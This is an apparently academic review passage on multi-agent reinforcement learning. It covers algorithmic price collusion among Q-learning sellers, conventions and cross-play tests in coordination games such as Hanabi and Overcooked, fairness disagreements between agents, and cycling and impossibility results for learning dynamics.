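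Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each seller's most profitable policy against its partner's fixed policy. Switching to that policy would have raised the seller's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were playing a best response, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair. A one-period price cut usually fails because the seller then returns to its old policy, whereas the best policy accounts for the partner's reaction and can keep deviating.

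These figures seem to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that about half of their sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium and that sellers lost only 0.2 percent on average by not playing a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only single-step changes from states that the sellers reach in normal play. Such a check would miss a plan that leaves those states and deviates again.

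Shorter training accounts for part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five more pairs until they met the original stopping rule, and the best deviation still gained 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few to estimate the size of the gain precisely, but they suggest that longer training does not remove it.

In another, less informative test, they matched each trained seller with a scripted one that started at a cooperative price and would switch permanently to the competitive price if undercut. Within four periods, 77 percent of the trained sellers undercut it. This shows that the trained sellers had not learned a general response to threats, but it is weak evidence of how they behave with their own partners, since they coordinate badly with unfamiliar sellers of any kind.

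### Estimates left over from early training

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain how sellers could miss a profitable deviation after so much training. As exploration fades, the sellers visit fewer and fewer states, so most of the table keeps its initial values or reflects a handful of samples. Calvano and colleagues' figures look more reassuring. In their main setting, random exploration alone updates each estimate about 20 times, which leaves the initial value with a weight of less than 4 percent.

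The timing of those updates matters more than their number. A given entry is visited purely by chance only when both sellers explore in one period and the seller whose table it is explores again in the next, so the rate of such visits is proportional to the cube of the exploration rate. Half of them occur in the first 58,000 periods, when the rival still picks at least 79 percent of its prices at random, and 90 percent occur in the first 192,000 periods, when that share is still at least 46 percent. So most of the table has been trained, but largely against a rival that priced much more randomly than it does later.

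This could also explain part of the supposed punishment. Against a rival that picks among the 15 prices at random, the most profitable price in a single period is about 1.58. Sellers pushed into a rarely visited state might fall back on a price near that level, even if they had not learned to punish. Calvano and colleagues report that when the usual price was 1.78, the rival's next price averaged about 1.54 whatever the size of the forced cut. Such a response would also produce the extra drop after small cuts.

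If the outcome depends on how thinly agents explore, spreading the same exploration over more states should change it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the length of training fixed and increased the number of prices from 15 to 200. The price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23, and the differences between pairs almost disappeared. With 200 prices, a pair's history hardly affected its average price.

They interpret the trained pairs as being in a self-confirming equilibrium, but do not prove it. This interpretation fits most of the evidence, since the sellers' usual prices last only because neither seller tries the policies that would earn more. But the threat against deviating is partly real, because the simplest deviation does lose money.

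### What happens with a new partner

A seller that had learned a general strategy for sustaining high prices should be able to use it with other sellers trained in the same way. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different runs and kept their policies frozen, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell just as far when both sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. (The next section discusses such tests in general.)

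Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test but let the sellers keep learning, without further exploration. The average profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then recovered to somewhat below its original level. The new pairs stabilised in less than a tenth of the time the original training took.

The recovery shows that high prices do not depend on one lucky combination of sellers. The recovery is weaker evidence that the sellers brought useful knowledge with them, because the original pairs could not settle until their exploration had almost ended, while the new pairs did not explore at all. A regulator who replaced one seller's software would therefore disrupt high prices only temporarily if the agents kept learning. Relearning took tens of thousands of periods, during which the sellers would earn less.

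### Initial estimates and early luck

On average, the initial table made only a moderate difference to Calvano and colleagues' sellers. The researchers tried starting values that assumed a rival charging the competitive price, values that assumed a grim-trigger rival, and very high values for every price. The average profit gain always stayed well above 70 percent.

The very high values are an example of optimistic initialisation, a common way to make an agent explore. When a seller first tries a price, it earns less than it estimated, so it lowers the estimate and moves on to another price. With these values and no random exploration, the sellers learned to collude almost perfectly.

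Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that early chance events can permanently fix the price an individual pair of sellers charges. The sellers explore by softmax choice until a deadline and then always choose the price they rate highest. A high price lasts forever if two conditions hold at the deadline. First, each seller must rate that price highest both in the current state and in the state where everyone has just charged it. Second, in the state where everyone has just charged it, each seller must value no other price at more than the profit from charging the high price forever. Both conditions concern the sellers' estimates, so a high price can last even when undercutting it would be profitable.

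These conditions can arise even if every estimate starts at zero. Suppose that by chance all sellers draw the same high price in every period before the deadline. The estimate for that price rises, while the estimates for undercutting stay at zero because nobody has tried it, so nobody tries it after the deadline either. Chica and colleagues calculate a lower bound on the probability of lock-in from this one sequence. For two sellers and 15 prices, the bound is at most 1 in 50,625, so it proves that lock-in is possible but doesn't indicate how often it happens.

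The competitive price can lock in for the same reason. The game and the initial table are identical in both cases, so the random draws during exploration determine which price locks in. If the initial estimates are also random, they alone can determine it. Chica and colleagues extend the lock-in result to exploration that decays quickly enough, as in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. They add that after long exploration, the conditions may instead hold because the sellers have learned about real punishment.

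### High prices without memory

Sellers that cannot remember past prices cannot punish a rival for cutting its price, yet some of them still cooperate if they keep exploring. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, which studies the Q-learners described earlier, attributes this to correlated errors in the agents' estimates of each action's value. The agents explore independently, but each one's payoff depends on both actions, so their estimates tend to move together and they often switch actions at nearly the same time.

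With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used above, such an agent usually cooperates at the same time as its partner, earning 3, or defects at the same time, earning 1. It rarely spends long earning the 5 that comes from defecting against a cooperator. The paper calls this "spontaneous coupling" and shows that agents avoid it if they update their value estimates for all actions at the same speed.

Coupling does not occur in every run. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, simulated 1,000 pairs of memoryless Q-learners in the same dilemma with identical settings. After 100,000 steps, their estimates formed a high cluster, where the agents had become coupled, and a low cluster, where they had not. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, observes that cooperation between such agents can last a long time from a favourable start, but that agents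 starting from mutual defection may struggle to return to it.

In the very long run, the agents' starting point may not affect the outcome. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) study memoryless Q-learners in games where the seller with the lower price takes the whole market. Without exploration, any common price can last forever. But Xu and Zhao prove that if the agents keep exploring at a small constant rate, only the competitive outcome is stochastically stable. A single exploratory move can start the agents on a path away from any higher price, while leaving the competitive outcome takes at least two.

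The collapse can still be extremely slow, because exploration also inflates the estimates for low prices. When a Q-learner tries a price that earns nothing, it moves its estimate for that price towards the discounted value of its best action. If its estimate for its best price is 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, the estimate for the price that earned nothing moves towards 9. The sellers undercut each other until they reach an overvalued low price, which earns too little, and both then return to higher prices. Each cycle corrects some of the inflated estimates, but further exploration inflates them again.

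In Xu and Zhao's simulations, the time to reach the competitive outcome grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor. This time became manageable when they prevented at least one seller from exploring unprofitable prices. Their proof does not cover softmax exploration. Other work they cite finds that mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be stochastically stable under softmax exploration.

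### When owners choose how much their agents explore

All these results take the exploration rate as given, but a firm can choose how its software explores. In Conjeaud's model, two owners each choose a constant exploration rate for a memoryless Q-learner and then receive its long-run average payoff. Conjeaud proves that in every Nash equilibrium between the owners, both earn more than the competitive payoff. This holds whether the agents' initial estimates are random or the owners choose them.

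The proof relies on what happens when only one agent explores. Both agents eventually prefer the competitive action, but the explorer sometimes picks a more cooperative one at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that picks at random in 10 percent of rounds cooperates in 5 percent of them. It earns 0.95 on average, while its partner earns 1.2. If the other agent explores, an owner can thus always earn more than the competitive payoff of 1 by switching off exploration in their own agent. If neither agent explores, some initial estimates lead to lasting cooperation, so the expected payoff is again above 1.

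Zero exploration by both agents is therefore an equilibrium. In simulations of a market with 15 prices, Conjeaud found a second equilibrium, in which both agents explore more than would maximise their joint profit. An owner gains from extra exploration because its agent learns sooner that defecting is profitable, and can exploit the other agent until that agent learns the same.

Conjeaud's conclusion about equilibrium payoffs does not depend on the agents' initial estimates, but the behaviour of a particular pair of agents can still depend on them. If neither agent explores, one pair may start with estimates that lead to permanent cooperation, while another pair whose owners made the same choices ends at the competitive outcome.

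## Conventions that work only between agents trained together

When pricing agents from different training runs were paired, most of their high prices disappeared. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso re-pair agents in this way to test whether a behaviour is an individual strategy or a convention of the pair. A convention, such as driving on the right, is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works only because others follow it too.

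While an agent's partner stays the same, a convention can look like a skill that pays off with anyone, such as collecting apples quickly, or like a strategy that is best whatever the partner does, such as defecting in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A researcher has to change the partner to distinguish a convention from either of these.

### How separate runs break a tie

Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Swapping the names A and B leaves the game unchanged, so the game has a symmetry. If p and q are the agents' probabilities of choosing A, the plain gradient gives

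$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2q-1, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = 2p-1.$$

At p = q = 1/2 neither agent changes its policy, but even a tiny random imbalance toward A or B grows. The pair ends at A if p + q starts above 1 and at B if it starts below. Researchers call this symmetry breaking. Payoff dominance and risk dominance cannot predict its direction, because the two equilibria are identical apart from their names.

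About half of all runs therefore end at A and half at B. Two agents from the same run always score 1 together. Agents from different runs match in about half of pairings, so they score 0.5 on average, no better than if both chose at random. With ten interchangeable actions, the average would be 0.1.

### Reading a table of runs against runs

Cross-play is a test in which agents from separate training runs play each other. The results form a table, with a row for the run that supplies the first agent and a column for the run that supplies the second. Here are four runs of the matching game, three of which ended at A:

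| | Run 1 (A) | Run 2 (B) | Run 3 (A) | Run 4 (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (A)** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Run 2 (B)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 3 (A)** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Run 4 (A)** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which agents earn with the partner they trained with. If Jᵢⱼ is the entry in row i and column j, and S is the number of runs, the two averages are

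$$\text{SP} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i J_{ii}, \qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} J_{ij}.$$

Here the average self-play (SP) score is 1 and the average cross-play (XP) score is 0.5. In a cooperative game, a large gap between the two means that the agents rely on something specific to their training partner. If both averages are low, the agents have not learned the task. If both are high, the agents may have learned a skill, or every run may have settled on the same convention, and we cannot tell which from the table.

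The average also hides the pattern, since no pair in the table scores 0.5. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* that cross-play scores also tend to cluster in a real learning task, so they recommend using enough seeds to capture every cluster. In the matching game, four runs all end at the same action one time in eight, and the table would then show no gap.

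An early measure of the gap came from Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of independent learners in grid games, changing only the random seed, and then played every first agent against every second agent. Their measure of joint policy correlation is the share of reward lost off the diagonal, (SP − XP)/SP. (For the middle Laser Tag map they print 62.5 percent, but their own averages give 60.7.)

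| Game | With training partner | With other runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser Tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser Tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 60.7% |
| Laser Tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering, without tagging | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

Agents collect apples in Gathering and walk to a destination in Pathfind, and neither skill depends much on the partner. In Laser Tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice, and the table gives the two agents' combined points. The losses in Laser Tag show that the policies were fitted to their training partners, but an agent might simply have learned where one particular rival tends to go, which would not be a convention in the strict sense.

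### Hanabi and Other-Play

Conventions are easier to identify in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank, and the maximum team score is 25 points. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, explains that when players share a convention, they also learn something when a teammate doesn't signal, because it rules out the situations that call for a signal.

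In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve Hanabi agents with a strong self-play method, using three seeds for each of four network designs. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one cross-play pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

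Their remedy, Other-Play, changes what agents maximise in training. Let Φ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as permutations of the colours in Hanabi. Instead of its score with a fixed partner, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

its average score with a partner whose labels have been shuffled at random. Suppose two players must choose the same one of ten levers, nine of which pay 1 and one of which pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine. After shuffling, the partner pulls the same lever only one time in nine, so that policy is worth 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one of its kind, so shuffling never moves it, and Other-Play selects it for 0.9.

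In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable raised it further, to 22.07.

Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club, who averaged 15.75 points with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their seed, so scoring well with agents from other seeds did not guarantee scoring well with people.

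### The best results of 2025 and 2026

A simpler change has since let agents from separate training runs play Hanabi together almost as well as they play with the partners they trained with. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, added a large reward for randomness (an entropy bonus) during training, then had each agent always take its most probable action afterwards. Increasing the bonus's weight from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the two-player cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score stayed at about 24.5. In the four-player game, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10.

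They also prove that in any fully cooperative game with a fixed number of steps, a large enough bonus leads exact policy gradient to the same joint policy from every starting point. As described earlier, exploration erases the influence of the starting point. An earlier version of the theorem also covered noisy gradient estimates, but Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part after finding a mistake in its proof.

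The bonus can also rule out good policies. In one of their examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light, whose meaning is arbitrary, give up 8 points to show him the animal, or opt out for 1 point. Always showing the animal would earn 2 points if Bob then guessed correctly. But with a bonus large enough to make the runs compatible, Bob guesses too randomly for showing the animal to earn more than opting out, so Alice learns to opt out.

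Other studies vary more than the random seed. Wolski and colleagues trained Other-Play agents for the cooperative card game Yokai with eleven versions of the code. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between agents from different runs of the same version and 4.85 between agents from different versions. Changing the training method has a larger effect. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that agents trained with most earlier methods score much lower when their partners were trained with a different method.

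The strongest recent results come from language models that write a policy as a computer program and improve it by running test games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write programs that would work with independently written partners. Each run started from scratch with a differently worded prompt. In Overcooked V2, a cooking game, the programs had the best cross-play scores on all six layouts. On a layout where partners must agree on a convention during play, ordinary self-play agents scored 194 with their training partner and −30 with others, while programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218, respectively.

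For Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also gave the models a written set of conventions that human players use. In a hybrid method, they then trained a neural network by self-play while rewarding it for matching the program's moves. These are their average scores:

| Two-player Hanabi agents | With training partner | With other runs | With bots trained on human games | With a bot that follows the written conventions |
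|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with a high entropy bonus | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's programs, given the conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid, using GPT-6 Astra's programs | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The second row shows why cross-play between runs is not enough. The entropy bonus removed the path dependence, since every run reached a compatible policy. But these agents did no better with human-like partners than ordinary self-play agents, because all the runs had converged on a way of playing that people do not use.

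Language models may coordinate well partly because they learned from similar text, which gives separate runs a common starting point. Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the whole result, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six Overcooked layouts. Greater ability alone does not remove conventions. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest possible self-play score instead, the more capable models produced a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can also fail in much simpler games when each treats a different arbitrary code as the natural one.

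Most of these tests use artificial partners. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether the resulting rankings hold with human partners.

### Agents with different standards of fairness

In all these games the players want the same thing, so either convention would suit them equally well. This changes when each convention favours a different player. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study an unequal version of Bach or Stravinsky, another name for the Battle of the Sexes:

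| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the larger total payoff, 5 instead of 4, but Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, 2 instead of 1. Maximising the product of the two payoffs leads to an even mixture of Bach and Stravinsky, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. All three standards are impartial, in that swapping the players' names would not change the result, yet they lead to different outcomes.

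In an earlier working draft, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, trained agents for the repeated game with a form of tit-for-tat. Each agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen standard, and a punishment policy for use against defectors. The draft reports average payoffs over 40 runs:

| Standards of the two agents | Same run | Different runs |
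|---|---|---|
| Both maximise the total | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Both avoid inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| One of each | – | 0.00, 0.00 |

Agents from different runs did well only if they shared a standard, and otherwise earned nothing. The problem also arises when nobody chooses a standard explicitly. With LOLA, an opponent-shaping method covered later, different runs settled on different outcomes, and average payoffs fell from 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play to 1.30 and 0.70 in cross-play. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the one obvious cooperative outcome, LOLA agents from different runs still cooperated.

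Agents can fail this way even when both are competent and neither is trying to exploit the other. Suppose two companies train negotiating agents separately, and each picks a defensible standard of fairness. Each agent performs almost perfectly against a copy of itself, so neither company's tests reveal a fault. When the two agents meet, they get nothing, because each is playing its part in a different good outcome. In a more complex grid game, the tit-for-tat agents mistook the other's standard of fairness for defection and punished it.

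Agreement is easier in a symmetric game. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, a fair coin toss that both agents can see would satisfy every impartial standard. In the unequal game, the coin toss is only one of the competing proposals.

### Can agents settle the matter when they meet?

Capable agents might notice the mismatch and adapt, or negotiate before playing. Stastny and colleagues tested a version of this by giving each agent a set of acceptable standards. When an agent detected that its partner was following a different standard, it drew a new one from its set. Coordination then failed only when the two sets had no standard in common.

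However, flexibility has a price. In the working draft, the agents announce their sets in advance and choose at random from the standards they share. Suppose that the first agent either accepts both standards or insists on the larger total, while the second either accepts both or insists on equality:

| | Second accepts both | Second insists |
|---|---|---|
| **First accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
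| **First insists** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken, where insisting corresponds to driving straight, so negotiation has replaced one equilibrium selection problem with another. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent insists one third of the time, so they still fail in one meeting out of nine, compared with every meeting before. In the simple matching game, by contrast, an agent never loses by accepting both A and B.

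In a 1956 example that the draft quotes, Thomas Schelling described the advantage of insisting. A buyer's agent who demonstrably cannot pay more than $16,000 for a house gets that price, unless the seller has made an equally firm commitment to $19,000.

Current language models may fail less often for a different reason. In the bargaining game of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the models accepted most offers, whereas people made concessions guided by fairness norms. This avoids breakdowns, but it also gives the other side a reason to insist on its own terms. The reply therefore holds where interests coincide and the agents have time to adapt. Where interests conflict, failures become less frequent but can still happen whenever two agents each expect the other to yield.

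### If re-paired agents re-learn quickly

Some agents recover from a mismatch so quickly that their old convention hardly seems like a lasting outcome. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) reports results for three pairs of people, who mismatched in 5 of 18 tasks on the first try and in none by the fifth. The re-paired pricing agents that kept learning also recovered, but far more slowly.

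Agents can recover their old score with a new partner, but their past training still affects which convention they settle on. Suppose an agent that chooses A with probability 0.9 meets one that chooses it with probability 0.2, and both learn by the plain gradient. Since 0.9 + 0.2 is more than 1, they settle on A. If the first agent had started at 0.7, they would have settled on B. The score returns to 1 either way. In the unequal Bach or Stravinsky game, the choice of convention would also determine whether the first player gets 4 or 2.

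Fast learning can preserve a convention. A newcomer to a large group that always plays A meets only partners who play A, so it soon plays A too. The faster newcomers adapt, the less they disturb the group. The group can therefore keep its convention permanently, even if individual agents change theirs quickly.

Whether re-learning helps a single pair depends on how long it takes compared with how long the partners stay together. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) argues that there may be no single strategy that works with every new partner, and proposes measuring how efficiently an agent adapts as well as its initial score. Agents that need 10,000 rounds to re-learn but change partners every 1,000 would spend most of their time mismatched, even if every pair would coordinate perfectly given enough time.

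## Cycles: learning that never settles

In some games, each pair of agents settles on a convention, though different pairs may settle on different ones. In other games, the agents never stop changing their policies. For example, players who follow the replicator dynamics in Matching Pennies circle the equilibrium forever. The cause of this cycling is not specific to that game or learning rule.

### Why simultaneous gradients rotate

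A single agent that follows its gradient climbs a hill. It cannot come back to an earlier policy, because its value keeps rising. When several agents each follow their own gradient, there may be no common hill. Suppose two agents have policies described by single numbers x and y. The Jacobian of their gradients records how each agent's gradient changes when either policy changes:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} \partial^2 V_1/\partial x^2 & \partial^2 V_1/\partial x\,\partial y \\ \partial^2 V_2/\partial x\,\partial y & \partial^2 V_2/\partial y^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

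If J is symmetric everywhere, both agents climb the same potential. In the Stag Hunt, the gradients are 4q − 3 and 4p − 3, so both off-diagonal entries of J are 4. In Matching Pennies, the gradients are 4q − 2 and −(4p − 2), so the off-diagonal entries are 4 and −4, and these opposite signs make the agents circle instead of climb.

Any Jacobian is the sum of a symmetric part, S = (J + Jᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (J − Jᵀ)/2. Let z be the agents' displacement from an equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, dz/dt = Jz, and the squared distance changes at the rate

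$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert z\rVert^2 = 2z^\top J z = 2z^\top S z,$$

because zᵀAz is always zero. At any moment, therefore, only the symmetric part moves the agents towards the equilibrium or away from it, while the antisymmetric part turns them sideways.

In the simplest case, one player chooses x to maximise xy and the other chooses y to minimise it. Gradient learning then follows dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x. The symmetric part of the Jacobian is zero, so x² + y² stays constant and the point (x, y) circles the equilibrium at (0, 0).

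Real learners take steps of some size η. Each step follows the circle's tangent, so it ends slightly outside the circle. The squared distance from the center grows by a factor of 1 + η² per step. With η = 0.1, the distance is 1.64 times as large after 100 steps. If the second player instead updates after seeing the first player's new x, the quantity x² + ηxy + y² stays constant, and the distance never varies by more than about 5 percent.

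### In zero-sum games, almost every start comes back

Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that this circling is typical of two-player zero-sum games when players use a family of learning rules called "follow the regularised leader". Each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned, and plays the mixed strategy with the highest expected total minus a penalty, which usually discourages relying on one action. One choice of penalty gives the replicator dynamics.

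Their theorem concerns games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. In continuous time, almost every starting point is recurrent, meaning that the players return arbitrarily close to it infinitely often. A player's payoffs from its actions do not depend on its own strategy, so a set of starting points, measured in differences between the running totals, keeps its volume as it moves. A conserved quantity also keeps the set in a bounded region. For Matching Pennies under the replicator dynamics, this quantity amounts to the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q) from earlier. The theorem then follows from Henri Poincaré's 1890 proof that almost every path in such a system must return near its start.

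The result holds even if the two players use different penalties, and it extends to networks of zero-sum games. If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually stop using the actions that appear in no equilibrium and cycle among the rest. They converge to a single point only if the game has a unique equilibrium without randomisation.

### Shapley's game

Cycles in zero-sum games are delicate, since each start has its own loop and a slight change to the learning rule can make the players spiral in or out. Shapley's 1964 example has a cycle that attracts nearby players. In this version, the row player wants to match the column player, who wants to be one action ahead (with 1 following 3):

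| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose among their actions at random with equal probability. From (1, 1), the column player gains by switching to 2, and the row player then gains by switching to 2 as well. If the players keep responding this way, play passes through six cells before it returns to (1, 1).

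Under fictitious play, each player responds to the other's whole record, so a longer record takes longer to overturn. Once the pattern is established, each stay in a cell lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before. As a result, even the share of past rounds in which a player chose a given action never settles and keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 percent.

No player can gain by leaving the six cells. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* uses this property to prove that such cycles are attractors under both the best-response and the replicator dynamics. Players who start near such a cycle are drawn to it, whereas in Matching Pennies the starting point determines which loop they follow.

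### No uncoupled rule reaches equilibrium in every game

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proved that no rule in a large class of learning rules, called uncoupled, is guaranteed to converge to Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Independent learners are uncoupled, since they learn only from their own rewards.

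One of their proofs uses a game by James Jordan in which three players sit in a ring. Each has two actions and earns 1 by choosing differently from the next player. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability one half. Suppose player 3's reward for one kind of mismatch rises slightly. To keep player 3 indifferent, player 1 must then play its first action with probability 0.51, say, while the other two stay at one half. A learning rule that always finds the equilibrium must converge to this new one.

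But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and an uncoupled rule cannot take player 3's payoffs into account. In the original game, player 1's probability must therefore also stay at 0.51 when the others are at one half. The same holds for every nearby probability and for every player, so when one player alone moves slightly away from one half, the rule does not move that player back. The diagonal entries of the rule's Jacobian are therefore all zero, which means its eigenvalues sum to zero. Stability would require all the eigenvalues to have negative real parts, and then they could not sum to zero.

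The theorem covers smooth differential equations without memory or randomness, and it requires small displacements from the equilibrium to die out exponentially. It applies to any family of games that includes all small variations of Jordan's game, so it does not depend on a numerical coincidence. Convergence is still possible in special classes of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where each player can infer the other's payoffs from their own.

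Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, describe the impossibility result as extending to random rules and discrete time. That claim is too broad without further conditions. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium (one in which no player randomises) with probability 1, whenever the game has one. Hart and Mas-Colell describe such rules as search procedures.

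### A game that defeats even fully informed rules

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) drops the restriction on information. It lets learning rules use every player's payoffs, but requires them to be continuous and deterministic and to leave play unchanged at every Nash equilibrium. A rule counts as converging if some continuous function of the players' strategies decreases whenever play is outside the set of equilibria and is constant on each connected piece of that set.

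At least one game with two players and three actions each has no learning rule with the required measure of progress. The game's equilibria form a closed loop, and such a rule would have to shrink the space of all joint strategies continuously onto that loop. This is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space does not.

The theorem has a limited scope. Biggar and colleagues point out that the rule "go directly to one chosen equilibrium" reaches an equilibrium from every start in every game, including this one. In the loop game, this rule violates only the last requirement, because it moves players away from points near one equilibrium and towards another on the same loop, where the measure must have the same value throughout. The loop also depends on a coincidence in the payoffs that almost any change to them would destroy. Milionis and colleagues themselves prove that convergent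 rules exist for games without such coincidences.

But going directly to an equilibrium requires knowing where it is, and no efficient method of computing one is known. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this is the real obstacle, and that if each step of a convergent rule were easy to compute in every game, equilibria could also be found efficiently. This would be surprising, because a rule with easy steps could still take exponentially many of them. They prove this conjecture for one specific family of rules, but not in general.

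Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, found that the impossibility persists even for approximate equilibria, if strategies must be within about 0.09 of a best response when payoffs run from 0 to 1. This result also covers small variations of the loop game, but it only rules out dynamics whose long-run behaviour is exactly the set of approximate equilibria. The 2003 theorem is more relevant to ordinary independent learners, because its restriction on information describes how they learn.

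### When a cycle is the worst that can happen

*Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2022) rules out chaos in some games with any number of players, extending a result that follows from the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem for two players. Each player must have two actions, at most one other player can affect each player's payoff, and the game must not split into unconnected parts. The payoffs can otherwise be arbitrary. Under follow-the-regularised-leader rules with suitable penalties, learning that stays away from the edges of the strategy space approaches an equilibrium, a repeating cycle, or a chain of equilibria joined by paths.

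Jordan's ring of three players satisfies these conditions. Removing the limit on who affects whom is enough to lose the guarantee. Czechowski and Piliouras show this with a chaotic game between three players who each have two actions.

### What the averages converge to

A common reply to these results is that cycling does little harm because time averages converge. The argument relies on regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned per round by always playing its best fixed action. In continuous time, follow-the-regularised-leader rules reduce regret to zero at a rate of 1/t, whatever the other players do. In two-player zero-sum games, if both players' regret goes to zero, their average strategies converge to Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, for instance, the strategies along every loop average to equal odds of heads and tails.

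In general-sum games, the guarantee is weaker. The record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria but may keep moving within that set. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player would earn more on average by committing to one fixed action while the others kept playing as the distribution prescribes. Garrido-Merchán notes that people often credit such learners with reaching correlated equilibria, a stricter concept in which a player also cannot gain by changing its action after learning which one the distribution assigned it.

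Coarse correlated equilibria can include plainly bad play. Suppose the matching game, in which two agents get 1 each for choosing the same letter, also has actions A′ and B′, which count as A and B but reduce the player's payoff by 0.1. No agent should ever choose A′ or B′. But if the agents play A′ together half the time and B′ together the other half, each earns 0.9, while an agent that switched to any fixed action would earn at most 0.5, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The replicator dynamics would eliminate A′ and B′, but the regret guarantee alone does not rule them out.

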